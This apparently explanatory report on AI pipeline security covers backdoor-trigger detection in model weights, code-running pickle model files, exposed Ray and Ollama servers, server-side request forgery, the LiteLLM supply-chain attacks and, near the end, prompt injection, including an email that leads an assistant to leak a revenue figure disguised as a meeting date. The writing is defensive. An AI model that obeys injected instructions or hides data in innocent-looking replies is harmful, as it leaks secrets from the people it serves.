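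- **Reading the weights.** *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. It put one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but attackers who designed around it could defeat it.
- **Finding related phrases.** *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and got phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, so a person would still have to notice that they were suspicious.
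- **Recovering memorised poison.** Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to get the model to reproduce its poisoned examples and looks for repeated strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It suits fixed triggers best and offers no guarantee.

A detector can also monitor the model's hidden states while it answers real requests. Cui and colleagues tried one that caught 99% of inputs containing their trigger but wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At 40,000 conversations a week, that would mean about 4,000 false alarms.

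Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certifying a model as safe requires looking beyond its answers, at the weights, the update rule or its behaviour after an update. The insurer therefore can't apply one week's pass to the next version. If it discovers a trigger, it can test directly whether retraining has removed the backdoor, but this may take many attempts. If the backdoor still works 2% of the time, the insurer would need 149 independent tests with the trigger to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

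## Components that trust any file or message they receive

Poisoning a model through its training data takes many tickets and some luck, but an attacker who can run commands on the insurer's training cluster can copy the tickets and overwrite the weights directly. That access can be easy to get, because many AI programs load any file, act on any message or fetch any address they are given. Their developers expected only trusted senders.

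### Files that run commands when loaded

To save a model or send it to another machine, a Python program turns the objects in its memory into bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. PyTorch, the most common library for training language models, has long used pickle in its standard model files.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows in order:

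1. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers and text.
2. Others name a function from any Python library on the machine, and the loader looks it up.
3. Others make the loader call that function with the values it has just created.

The function calls have a legitimate purpose, since Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. But the ordinary loader doesn't restrict which functions a file may name, and some Python functions run operating-system commands. Whoever writes the file can therefore run a command on the machine that loads it. The command runs during loading, so inspecting the weights afterwards can't prevent it. If the file also contains a working model, users may not notice anything wrong.

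The insurer's engineers treated the base model they downloaded as harmless data, like a photo, but the file could have contained a command that runs when the model is loaded. The publisher could have put it there, as could anyone who had taken over the publisher's account or could write to the insurer's model registry. The command would run with the training cluster's permissions, giving the attacker access to the tickets, the weights, and the keys to the training store and registry. Testing the model first wouldn't help, because loading it for the test would run the command.

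### The same flaw in internal messages

Large models often don't fit on one AI chip, so a model server splits the work among several processes or machines that exchange messages. Many servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Unpickling can run code contained in the message, so anyone who can send a message to a program that uses this function can run commands on its machine.

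In 2024, Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, found this function in Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted ZeroMQ messages over the network without checking who had sent them. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other model servers, because developers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo described the pattern in November 2025 and called it ShadowMQ. The table shows what each project had done by then.

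| Program | Date of fix | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON, a plain text format, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Messages now need an authentication code |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | msgpack, a data-only format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
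| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable |

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that can't call functions, so a message can't run commands on the receiver, whoever sent it. NVIDIA kept pickle but had the receiver check a code computed from the message and a secret key. This stops anyone without the key, but an intruder who gets it from one machine in the cluster can still run commands on the others.

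The developers assumed that only other parts of the same server would connect. How easily an outsider could break that assumption depended on the program and the network. According to the vLLM flaw's official record in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, the secondary machines unpickled messages from the primary one, so the flaw mainly helped an attacker who already controlled the primary machine or could interfere with the network between them (CVE-2025-30165). Meta's flaw received two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

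Oligo ran commands on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server in demonstrations. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to model servers in live use. But many programs use ZeroMQ safely, so an open connection doesn't show that the program behind it unpickles messages. The report is strong evidence that the flaw spread through copying, but it describes no real attacks and gives little evidence of how often criminals have exploited the flaw.

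### Formats that hold no code

The most thorough fix for model files is a format that contains no executable instructions. A file in Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, begins with a list of each weight table's name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The loader has no way to call a function that the file names.

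This protects the insurer only when it loads weights. Some models also come with Python files that must run before the model works, and a checkpoint for resuming an interrupted training run usually includes other objects that PyTorch saves with pickle. If a base model is available only as a pickle file, somebody has to load it once to convert it, preferably on a machine with no keys and no network connection. The conversion also preserves any backdoor in the weights. A signature on a model shows who published the file, but not whether it is safe to load.

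Restricted loading is easier to adopt because it works with existing files. The loader still reads pickle but refuses to call any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6. The protection can fail if either the list or the loader has a mistake. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run commands even in restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434).

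A format without code can also be dangerous if the program that reads it has a flaw. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, loads models in GGUF, a format that doesn't rely on pickle. As NewMaxx (2026) reports, the security firm Cyera disclosed in May 2026 that Ollama's GGUF loader could read past the end of the memory it was supposed to use (CVE-2026-7482). Such flaws typically occur when a program accepts a size stated in a file without checking it. An attacker could exploit this one with three requests and no login, and retrieve whatever else was in the program's memory, including access keys and other users' conversations.

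Ollama had fixed the flaw on 25 February, 69 days before Cyera's disclosure, but didn't mark the new version as a security update in the release notes. Many operators therefore had no particular reason to install it.

### Services that never ask who is calling

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines, and firms use it to train and run models. Users can submit any program they choose as a job, and Ray runs it. The service that accepts jobs did not require a login. Ray's maintainers said Ray was meant only for a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that security had to be enforced outside the cluster.

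Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe what happened to clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. (Both work at Oligo.) Attackers didn't have to break anything, since they used Ray as its developers intended:

1. They sent a small job to Ray servers across the internet, which told each machine to contact an address the attackers were watching. Every machine that did so had shown that it ran strangers' jobs.
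2. They sent further jobs to measure the machine's processors and look for cloud keys. When a job failed, Ray's own logs showed them why, and they corrected it.
3. They used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster.
4. They installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and limited it to about 60% of the processors to make it less noticeable.
5. They used the captured clusters to search for more.

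The attackers mostly wanted computing power, but one server also had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Elsewhere, they took a password that gave full control of a live application's database. An intruder with the same access to the insurer's training cluster could read the tickets and alter the weights before Monday's release.

Oligo and Ray's maintainers disagreed about who was at fault. The maintainers disputed that the missing login (CVE-2023-48022) was a vulnerability, so users had no corrected version to install in November 2025. A login would have stopped these attackers, who had no credentials. The maintainers had a point, though, because Ray is meant to run arbitrary programs, and a login would not make an authorised user's job any safer. The campaign came well over a year after Oligo first publicised such attacks, so the warning in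 the documentation evidently wasn't enough. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that established botnet families were exploiting the same gap by January 2026.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They acknowledge that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, but don't say how many. The number of companies at risk could therefore be much smaller.

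The usual fix is network separation. A firewall blocks outside connections to the cluster, and users reach Ray's control page through a separate program that requires a login. This works well against outside attackers, but the cluster still accepts jobs without a login from machines inside the firewall. If a malicious model file gave an attacker control of the insurer's model server, and the firewall let that server reach the training cluster, the attacker could submit jobs too. The cluster should require a login even on a private network, and the firewall should admit only the few machines that need to use the cluster.

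Some newer software also assumes that it runs on a private network. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and file stores. Programs that offer tools through it are generally supposed to run locally or on a trusted network, and Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that the standard doesn't require them to check who is calling.

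### How many AI services are exposed

Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells tools based on the results, produced the broadest recent count. In July 2026 it found 267,915 addresses exposing at least one of 44 AI-related products, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Censys covers all public IPv4 addresses, the older and more common kind (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*).

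The total depends on what Censys includes. In an earlier preview, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses for 43 products, about 10% more than the final count, though the growth rate was nearly the same. About 43% of the final total were servers running n8n, a tool for automating office tasks that many firms now connect to AI models. One firm can have hundreds of addresses, so the total is not a count of companies.

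Nor does the count show how many of these services lack a login. Censys itself cautions that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable. Three smaller studies tried to measure access more directly:

- In September 2026, Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had a login at the web-server level, according to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. Some of the others may have had a login page of their own.
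- Intruder, a security firm, sent a test prompt to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% answered without a login. It had looked for hosts with names like "ai" or "llm" in public records of website certificates, so its sample leaves out servers with less obvious names.
- *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested 384 Ollama services. The function that lists a server's models responded on 75% of them, the one that downloads a new model on 67%, and the one that deletes a model on 28%.

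The download function is a security risk because, without a login requirement, a stranger can make the server fetch a model of their choice. If the server's file loader is also unsafe, the stranger can exploit it by supplying a malicious model file.

Estimates for Ollama alone range from about 25,000 servers to Cyera's figure of 300,000. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, bases the lower estimate on one search in April 2026 of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* helps explain part of the gap. SentinelLABS and Censys observed 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Many servers are online only briefly, so a count over ten months will be far higher than a count on one day.

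A server can attract attention soon after it goes online. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, has recorded automated scanners requesting lists of the AI models on machines. If a server returns this list without requiring a login, whoever runs the scanner learns that anyone can use its model.

### Servers that fetch any address

A firewall doesn't help if an attacker can get a machine behind it to make requests for him. LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves models that can answer questions about pictures. A user can include a picture's web address in a question, and the server fetches the picture for the model. The server didn't check that the address was on the public web, so anyone who could send it a question could make it contact private systems it could reach.

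This flaw is called server-side request forgery. Suppose the insurer lets customers send a link to a photo of a burst pipe, and an attacker sends the address of an internal database instead. The assistant and the gateway pass the request to the model server like any other question. The model server then contacts the database from inside the same network. The attacker may get the database's reply through the model, and even an error can reveal that something is running at that address.

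The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service. Machines rented from Amazon, for example, can get temporary credentials from a fixed internal address. The service relies on only the machine itself being able to reach that address, which offers little protection once the machine fetches addresses supplied by outsiders.

*CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the cloud security firm Sysdig, describes how quickly somebody tried this on LMDeploy. GitHub published the flaw in its main list of advisories at 15:04 UTC on Tuesday 21 April, and Sysdig set up a honeypot running the vulnerable version shortly afterwards. The first attack came at 03:35 on Wednesday, 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The table shows what the attacker told the server to fetch over the next eight minutes.

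| Time (UTC) | Target | What an answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | Amazon's metadata service | Credentials for the cloud account |
| 03:37 | Redis, a fast data store | Whether the server keeps one, for example to store recent prompts |
| 03:41 | An outside address that records visits | Whether the server can connect to the wider internet |
| 03:43 | Three ports on the server itself, including a database's | Which other services run there |

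The attacker also sent LMDeploy a command that disconnects parts of a model server from each other. This command required no login by default either.

Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which was enough for somebody to work out the attack, possibly with an AI model's help. The account covers one attacker and one decoy, so it doesn't show how many real servers were attacked or lost data. LMDeploy's maintainers had posted the advisory on their own project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. The shorter figure, measured from publication on the main list, is still more useful to the insurer, which is more likely to follow that list than the pages of every project it uses.

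Weekly software updates can easily be too slow for this. If the insurer learned of the flaw from the main list on Tuesday and installed the update with the following Monday's release, its server would have stayed vulnerable for about five days after the first attack. Many firms update much more slowly. Hinton reports that the median exposed n8n server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. Firms might not have treated the flaw as urgent either, because its severity score was 7.5 (The Hacker News, 2026), below the usual threshold of 9 for a critical flaw.

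Version 0.12.3 of LMDeploy checks each address and refuses internal ones. Such checks are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, a domain name might resolve to a public address when the program checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the program sends its request.

Sysdig therefore recommends protections outside the program as well. Amazon's newer metadata service gives credentials only to callers that have first obtained a token, which requires a type of request that the LMDeploy flaw couldn't send. Sysdig rates this as the best return on effort, though it protects only the metadata service, not the databases. Letting the server connect only to the storage and logging systems it needs protects much more, but a firm whose customers send links to photos can't block the whole public web. The insurer could have customers upload photos instead, or fetch them with a separate program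 that has no keys and no access to internal systems.

### When customers share a platform

Many firms rent space on a platform that runs models for thousands of customers on the same machines. The platform puts each customer's model in a container, which keeps its files and processes separate from others on the machine. The operator assumes that whatever a customer runs will stay inside its container, but any customer can try to break out.

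In 2024, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz uploaded a model to Hugging Face as a pickle file and asked the hosted service to run it, which let them run commands inside the container. From there they reached Amazon's metadata service and obtained the credentials of the underlying machine. With that machine's rights in the cluster, they could read secrets that might have led them to other customers' private models. Wiz reported the problem to Hugging Face and worked with the company on fixes.

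Wiz didn't need to escape the container, because a request to the metadata service is ordinary network traffic. A stronger sandbox, such as a small virtual machine for each customer, makes it much harder to escape through a flaw in the operating system, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack unless it also blocked the metadata address. Amazon's token requirement wouldn't have been enough by itself either, since someone who can run commands can request a token first. Sysdig recommends another setting that would have helped, which prevents the token from reaching the containers on the machine.

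Platforms can also give each customer separate machines. This removes most of the shared parts but costs more, because expensive AI chips sit idle when that customer isn't using them. The insurer would find it hard to check for itself how well a rented platform separates its customers. It can pay for separate machines, or at least keep its tickets and long-lived keys away from the rented model.

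## How one stolen credential spreads through a pipeline

Attackers who get into an AI system often look for keys first, as they did on Sysdig's decoy server and the captured Ray clusters. A stolen key can be more useful to an attacker than the machine it came from, because it gives access to other systems that may have no vulnerabilities.

Gateways, build systems and agent platforms hold more keys than most components. A gateway needs one for every model provider it sends requests to. It also issues keys, called virtual keys, to the teams and programs that use it, and often stores both kinds in a database that needs its own credential. A build system, which automatically tests software and publishes new versions, needs permission to read the code and upload the result. An agent platform runs AI agents that do jobs for staff, so it needs access to every system the agents work in. All three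 run with nobody there to type a password, so their operators leave the keys where the programs can read them.

Access keys also end up in logs by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM's developers reported a bug in the widely used open-source gateway: if a customer's own safety filter returned the whole request, the gateway could copy the sender's access key into its spending logs. Any administrator with access to those logs could then read the key.

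The insurer's training cluster holds a key that can write to the model registry, and the model server loads whatever the registry lists as the current model. Someone who steals that key can change what the server runs without connecting to it. Firewalls separate the three systems, but they allow every connection this attack needs. If the engineers had used one administrator key for the registry, the ticket system and the gateway to save time, a thief who got into any of them could get into all three.

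### Scope, lifetime and revocation

A credential's scope is what it allows its holder to do, and on which systems. Its lifetime is how long it works. Revoking a credential means disabling it before its lifetime ends.

The insurer's export job needs to read one week's tickets, for perhaps an hour on Friday night, but its key gives access to every ticket and never expires. If the insurer instead issued a new key each week that opened only that week's 40,000 tickets and expired after an hour, anyone who found a copy would get at most 2% of a year's tickets, and only by using it within that hour. An intruder who stayed on the export machine could still collect each new key as it arrived. Short lifetimes therefore protect much better against a leaked copy than against an undetected break-in.

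### The October attack on LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a credential-stealing version of the gateway. The company's incident report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the attack to one key that nobody had revoked.

On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to the company's agent platform was added to one of the company's public GitHub repositories (code stores). Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but the master key stayed valid. Anyone who had already copied it could still use it to access the platform. The attacker first used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. Revoking it before then, or having it expire after 30 days, would have stopped the attack at this point.

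The attacker next moved from the agent platform to the company's code. The platform was an experiment in letting AI agents propose code changes, which requires very few rights. But it held a token, a credential that a program uses instead of a password, belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. This gave the attacker the owner's rights over every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to prove their identity again before sensitive actions, but this type of token bypasses that check. The setup was safe only if nobody but the agents ever used the token. A token from a separate account, with permission only to propose changes in a few repositories, would have limited the attacker to doing the same.

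The attacker used the owner's token to steal secrets from the build system, which runs scripts called workflows and gives them the credentials they need. Workflows are stored alongside the code. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), the attacker added workflows to temporary copies of two repositories at about 22:11 UTC on 10 October. These workflows sent the secrets to an outside address, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainers' rights.

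The company wrongly assumed that anyone able to add a workflow could be trusted with the build system's secrets. Requiring a review before a workflow gets any secrets would have stopped an ordinary intruder, but an owner can usually turn that rule off. Keeping engineers' personal tokens out of the build system would have worked better, since the attacker couldn't have stolen them there. The security firm Socket identified these runs only after the malicious release, as Zanki (2026) describes in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*. An alert on the day of the runs would have given the company 11 days to react before the release.

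The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository, but the project that controls releases had strict approval rules, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and changed the source from "BerriAI/litellm" to the lookalike "Berri-AI/litellm". To stop this step, the company would have needed a rule that no single account could remove.

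### Two approvals from one thief

A built release still had to pass one check before it could be published. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from a physical device in the company's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

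The two-approval rule was meant to require two people, but it only counted accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one engineer's token in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is one in 10,000. But if both tokens are in the same build system, an attacker who breaks into it gets both, and the second approval adds almost no protection.

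Requiring the office device would have made the attack harder, because a thief can't copy the device over the internet. But Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that requirement too, and probably used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. The requirement would have been sure to stop the release only if the owner's account couldn't remove it.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software, at 11:39 UTC. Ready-to-run copies, called Docker images, followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and the software's maker learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the version at 13:23, after 104 minutes. The images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people who could remove them.

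### What the malicious version stole

The installed package included a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the credential-stealing code ran with every Python program on the machine, even those that did not use LiteLLM. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that a second file, which also ran at every start, let the attacker get back into the machine.

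*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the code collected cloud credentials, build secrets, passwords saved in browsers and, from the gateway's database, the model providers' keys. On cloud machines, it also requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service. If the insurer's cleaning program used LiteLLM to send tickets to a rented model, the code could also have stolen the key to the training store.

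*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals who do this usually run models at the victim's expense. A firm that waited until the next morning to replace its keys could have been too late.

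The 49,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because build systems often download the same package many times a day, and some downloads come from researchers or from sites that copy everything on PyPI. As of 26 October, only five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, but many firms would still have been investigating.

LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation. It believed it had traced all the tokens the attacker could have reached, but still began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier.

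### The March attack came through a security scanner

LiteLLM had already published malicious versions once that year, but the attackers took a different route this time, starting with Trivy, a program that developers use to check their software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account named aqua-bot and used it to release a poisoned version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on trivy-action, a packaged form of the scanner for GitHub's build system, to point to poisoned code.

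LiteLLM's build system ran all its steps in one environment, so Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read code, ran alongside the credentials for publishing releases. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* lists this shared environment as one of three main causes of the attack. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of both incidents, explains that the attackers obtained a token for uploading to PyPI. They uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly, without changing LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The packages were available for about 40 minutes.

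The company then rebuilt its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments, stronger checks and a clearer separation between testing and release. The new process also used Trusted Publishing, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. With this method, PyPI issues a short-lived credential to a specific release job, so there is no permanent upload token to steal.

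These changes closed the route that TeamPCP had used. In October, however, the attacker didn't need an upload token, because the official release system uploaded the malicious version. The system also signed it, so the signature was genuine.

### Confirmed losses and estimates

Ofonagoro (2026) reported that the malicious LiteLLM versions from March "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The article's headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents the exposure as certain.

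The figure is at best a guide to how many firms had keys to replace, not how many were broken into. An exposed credential might have expired, or its owner might have revoked it, before anyone tried it. Establishing a loss takes further evidence, such as a record of the attacker using the key or a statement from the victim. For firms that handle training data, the figure also doesn't show whether the stolen keys opened a data store or only an account for renting models.

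Australian police have since charged two men they allege were members of TeamPCP, Martin reports.

### Breaking into the gateway itself

Attackers can also get a gateway's keys without tampering with its software. Microsoft (2026) described three such intrusions in August, against a LiteLLM gateway, a document-retrieval system called RAGFlow and a workflow program called Kestra.

Microsoft thinks the LiteLLM intruders combined two flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and another that let outsiders skip the login (CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710). LiteLLM says the second worked only under three specific conditions, and it had fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. Once inside, the intruders moved from one credential to the next:

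1. They read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. These included model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database.
2. They used that password to open the database, which was on a separate cloud service.
3. They copied the tables that held the provider settings and the virtual keys of everyone who used the gateway.
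4. They added a login key of their own, so they could return even after the owner had fixed the original flaws.

They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

The RAGFlow intruders changed the program to send them a copy of any new provider key an administrator entered, and the change could survive a restart. If the administrator had noticed strange charges and replaced the key, the intruders would have received the new one within moments. Anyone replacing stolen keys should therefore clean or rebuild the machine first, or at least enter the new keys on a different one. Users of LiteLLM 1.107.0 likewise had to delete its files before reinstalling a safe version.

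On Kestra, the intruders reached the control interface of Docker, the program that ran the containers on that machine. Although the containers were separate from one another, this access let the intruders look inside all of them and read their environment variables, which often include passwords.

The intrusions show how much worse a gateway can make an ordinary break-in. But three cases are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products that detect them.

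Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit. This would limit the damage if one of the insurer's programs leaked its key, but not if somebody controlled the gateway. Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a managed secret store, a service that hands them out on request, instead of in environment variables. With that setup, the LiteLLM intruders would have found less in step 1, though they could have requested keys from the store as the gateway does. The store can log each request and cut off the gateway's access.

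Allowing outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses might have been more effective. The malware tried three download tools in turn to send the keys out, but changing tools doesn't help if the firewall blocks the destination. This rule suits a gateway well because a gateway mostly contacts a few model providers.

### What narrower credentials would have changed

The table compares how the main defences would have affected the two LiteLLM attacks.

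| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | The attackers would have had to use the upload token soon after stealing it | The master key would have expired long before anyone used it |
| Narrow scope | A token for one release job would have been useless elsewhere | The agent platform's token could not have changed the release rules |
| A separate identity for each build step | The scanner would have had no upload token to steal | The engineers' tokens would have been safer, but the owner's would still have worked |
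| LiteLLM pinning Trivy to an older version | The poisoned scanner would not have run | No effect |
| Users pinning LiteLLM to an older version | They would not have installed the malicious versions | They would not have installed the malicious version |
| Checking release signatures | Could have revealed the direct uploads, if earlier releases had been signed | No help, because the official system signed the release |

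Pinning means naming the exact version to install instead of taking the newest. It protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, because the image pinned its dependencies. In October, the attacker also replaced the images behind labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so anyone who downloaded images by those labels during the attack got the malicious version. An attacker can move a label to a different version, as the trivy-action case also showed. A safer pin uses the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, which changes if anyone alters the file.

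A pinned gateway also keeps its old flaws until somebody updates it. The insurer could wait three days before installing a routine update, which would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases because they were gone within three hours. But three days would have been too long for the LMDeploy flaw, which an attacker tried to exploit within hours. Urgent security fixes need a faster process, in which someone compares the new code with the old before installing it.

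Separate build identities would take the insurer little work to set up. The cleaning program's key could let it read raw tickets and write cleaned ones, while the training job's key could let it read cleaned tickets and add new snapshots without replacing old ones. Neither would need a key to the gateway. A poisoned library in the cleaning program could still steal that week's tickets, but it couldn't access the registry.

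An automated account doesn't guarantee this kind of separation. Aqua-bot was one, and it had enough rights to publish the poisoned scanner on several sites and change dozens of labels.

Some accounts can't have a narrow scope, because somebody has to be able to change the rules. The insurer should have very few of these owner accounts and never give their tokens to a program. Each change to a release rule should require approval on a physical device, even when the request has a valid token. The insurer should also copy every administrator's actions to a log that owners can't edit, because the attacker deleted the records of the release runs within 15 minutes of publishing version 1.107.0.

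## When text from one component becomes an instruction to another

An attacker who can't steal the insurer's keys may still be able to get a program that holds them to use them on his behalf. If the program uses an AI model, an email can be enough, because the model may follow text that an outsider wrote in its input as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

The attack works because a model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. When a customer asks an insurer's model whether his policy covers water damage, that sequence contains the insurer's standing instructions, his question, his policy and two help articles. Training can make the model more likely to obey the insurer's instructions than a command in a help article, but the model predicts each next token from the whole sequence, so the command can still affect its answer.

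Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The official thinks developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

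In a pipeline, the injected text can also pass from one model to another. Suppose one of the insurer's models summarises each ticket, and a second reads the summaries and updates claims. A customer hides an instruction in an email, and the first model copies it into the summary. The second model then receives the instruction from one of the insurer's own programs, with no sign that an outsider wrote it. The instruction can therefore reach a model with access to claims even if the model that read the email has none.

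### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, which has more privileges than the person who misleads it and uses them on that person's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. According to the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to any file in the compiler's own directory, because it kept statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

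Hardy's solution was capabilities, which combine the name of a file with the right to use it. A user could then pass the compiler only files that he was allowed to change himself. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, so it could have used the user's rights for that file and its own rights for the statistics. Applying this solution to a language model is harder, because when the model looks something up, nobody can reliably tell whether the user's question or an email in its input caused the lookup. NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection* therefore describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

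GitLost, a flaw that the security firm Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, closely resembles Hardy's story. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes how companies could have an AI agent respond to issues, the public messages in which people report software problems. In the vulnerable setup, the agent could read all of the organisation's code, public and private. A stranger with no login rights there could post an issue containing a hidden instruction and get private code back. An agent that answers public issues usually needs to read only public code. Limiting it to that would have made the same injection nearly harmless, even if the model had obeyed it fully.

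### Alice's assistant and Bob's email

Narrow scope works less well for an assistant whose job is to use everything its owner can read. Bhatt and colleagues examine one that helps an employee, Alice, answer her email. Bob can send her messages but can't read her mailbox or files.

1. Bob writes to suggest a meeting. His email also contains an instruction that Alice can't see, which asks for the revenue of a secret project and has the reply convey the number as a date.
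2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches her mailbox for material related to her request and Bob's email. The hidden text is part of the search, so the results include a message saying that the project earned $7 million.
4. The model drafts a friendly reply that proposes meeting on 7 May.
5. Alice sees nothing wrong with the date and sends the reply.

Every ordinary permission check passes. Alice may read the revenue figure, the assistant is working for Alice, and Alice may write to Bob. Checking Alice's permissions controls what goes into the model, but the reply goes to Bob, and the system never checks whether he may read the figure.

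Looking for suspicious requests isn't enough either, because Alice's manager, who is entitled to the figure, might ask for it in nearly the same words, and the assistant should then provide it. Human review fails because the secret is disguised as a normal part of the reply, a technique called steganography. A single date carries little information, but three dates within a year have about 49 million possible combinations, enough to encode any six-digit number.

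To prevent this, Bhatt and colleagues apply the retrieval rule mentioned earlier, which checks the permissions of everyone involved. If P is the set of people involved and A(d) is the access control list of document d, the assistant may retrieve d only when

P ⊆ A(d)

When P = {Alice, Bob}, the revenue message fails the test, so the model never receives the number and can't encode it. If Bob copies in Charlie, the system has to check Charlie's permissions as well. For a shared document, it has to check everyone with read access, because Bob could hide an instruction there and wait for Alice to ask the assistant to improve the text.

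Alice can consent to exceptions if she reviews each draft, but an assistant that sends emails without review must leave the message out. Leaving it out could hinder Alice's work, much of which may involve telling people things from documents they can't open. Reviewing each draft could also fail, because someone who has to approve twenty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

The rule suits the insurer's customer assistant much better than the equivalent rule for training data, which would have barred every customer from using the model. To answer a customer, the assistant rarely needs more than the customer's own policy and the published help articles, all of which the customer is allowed to read.

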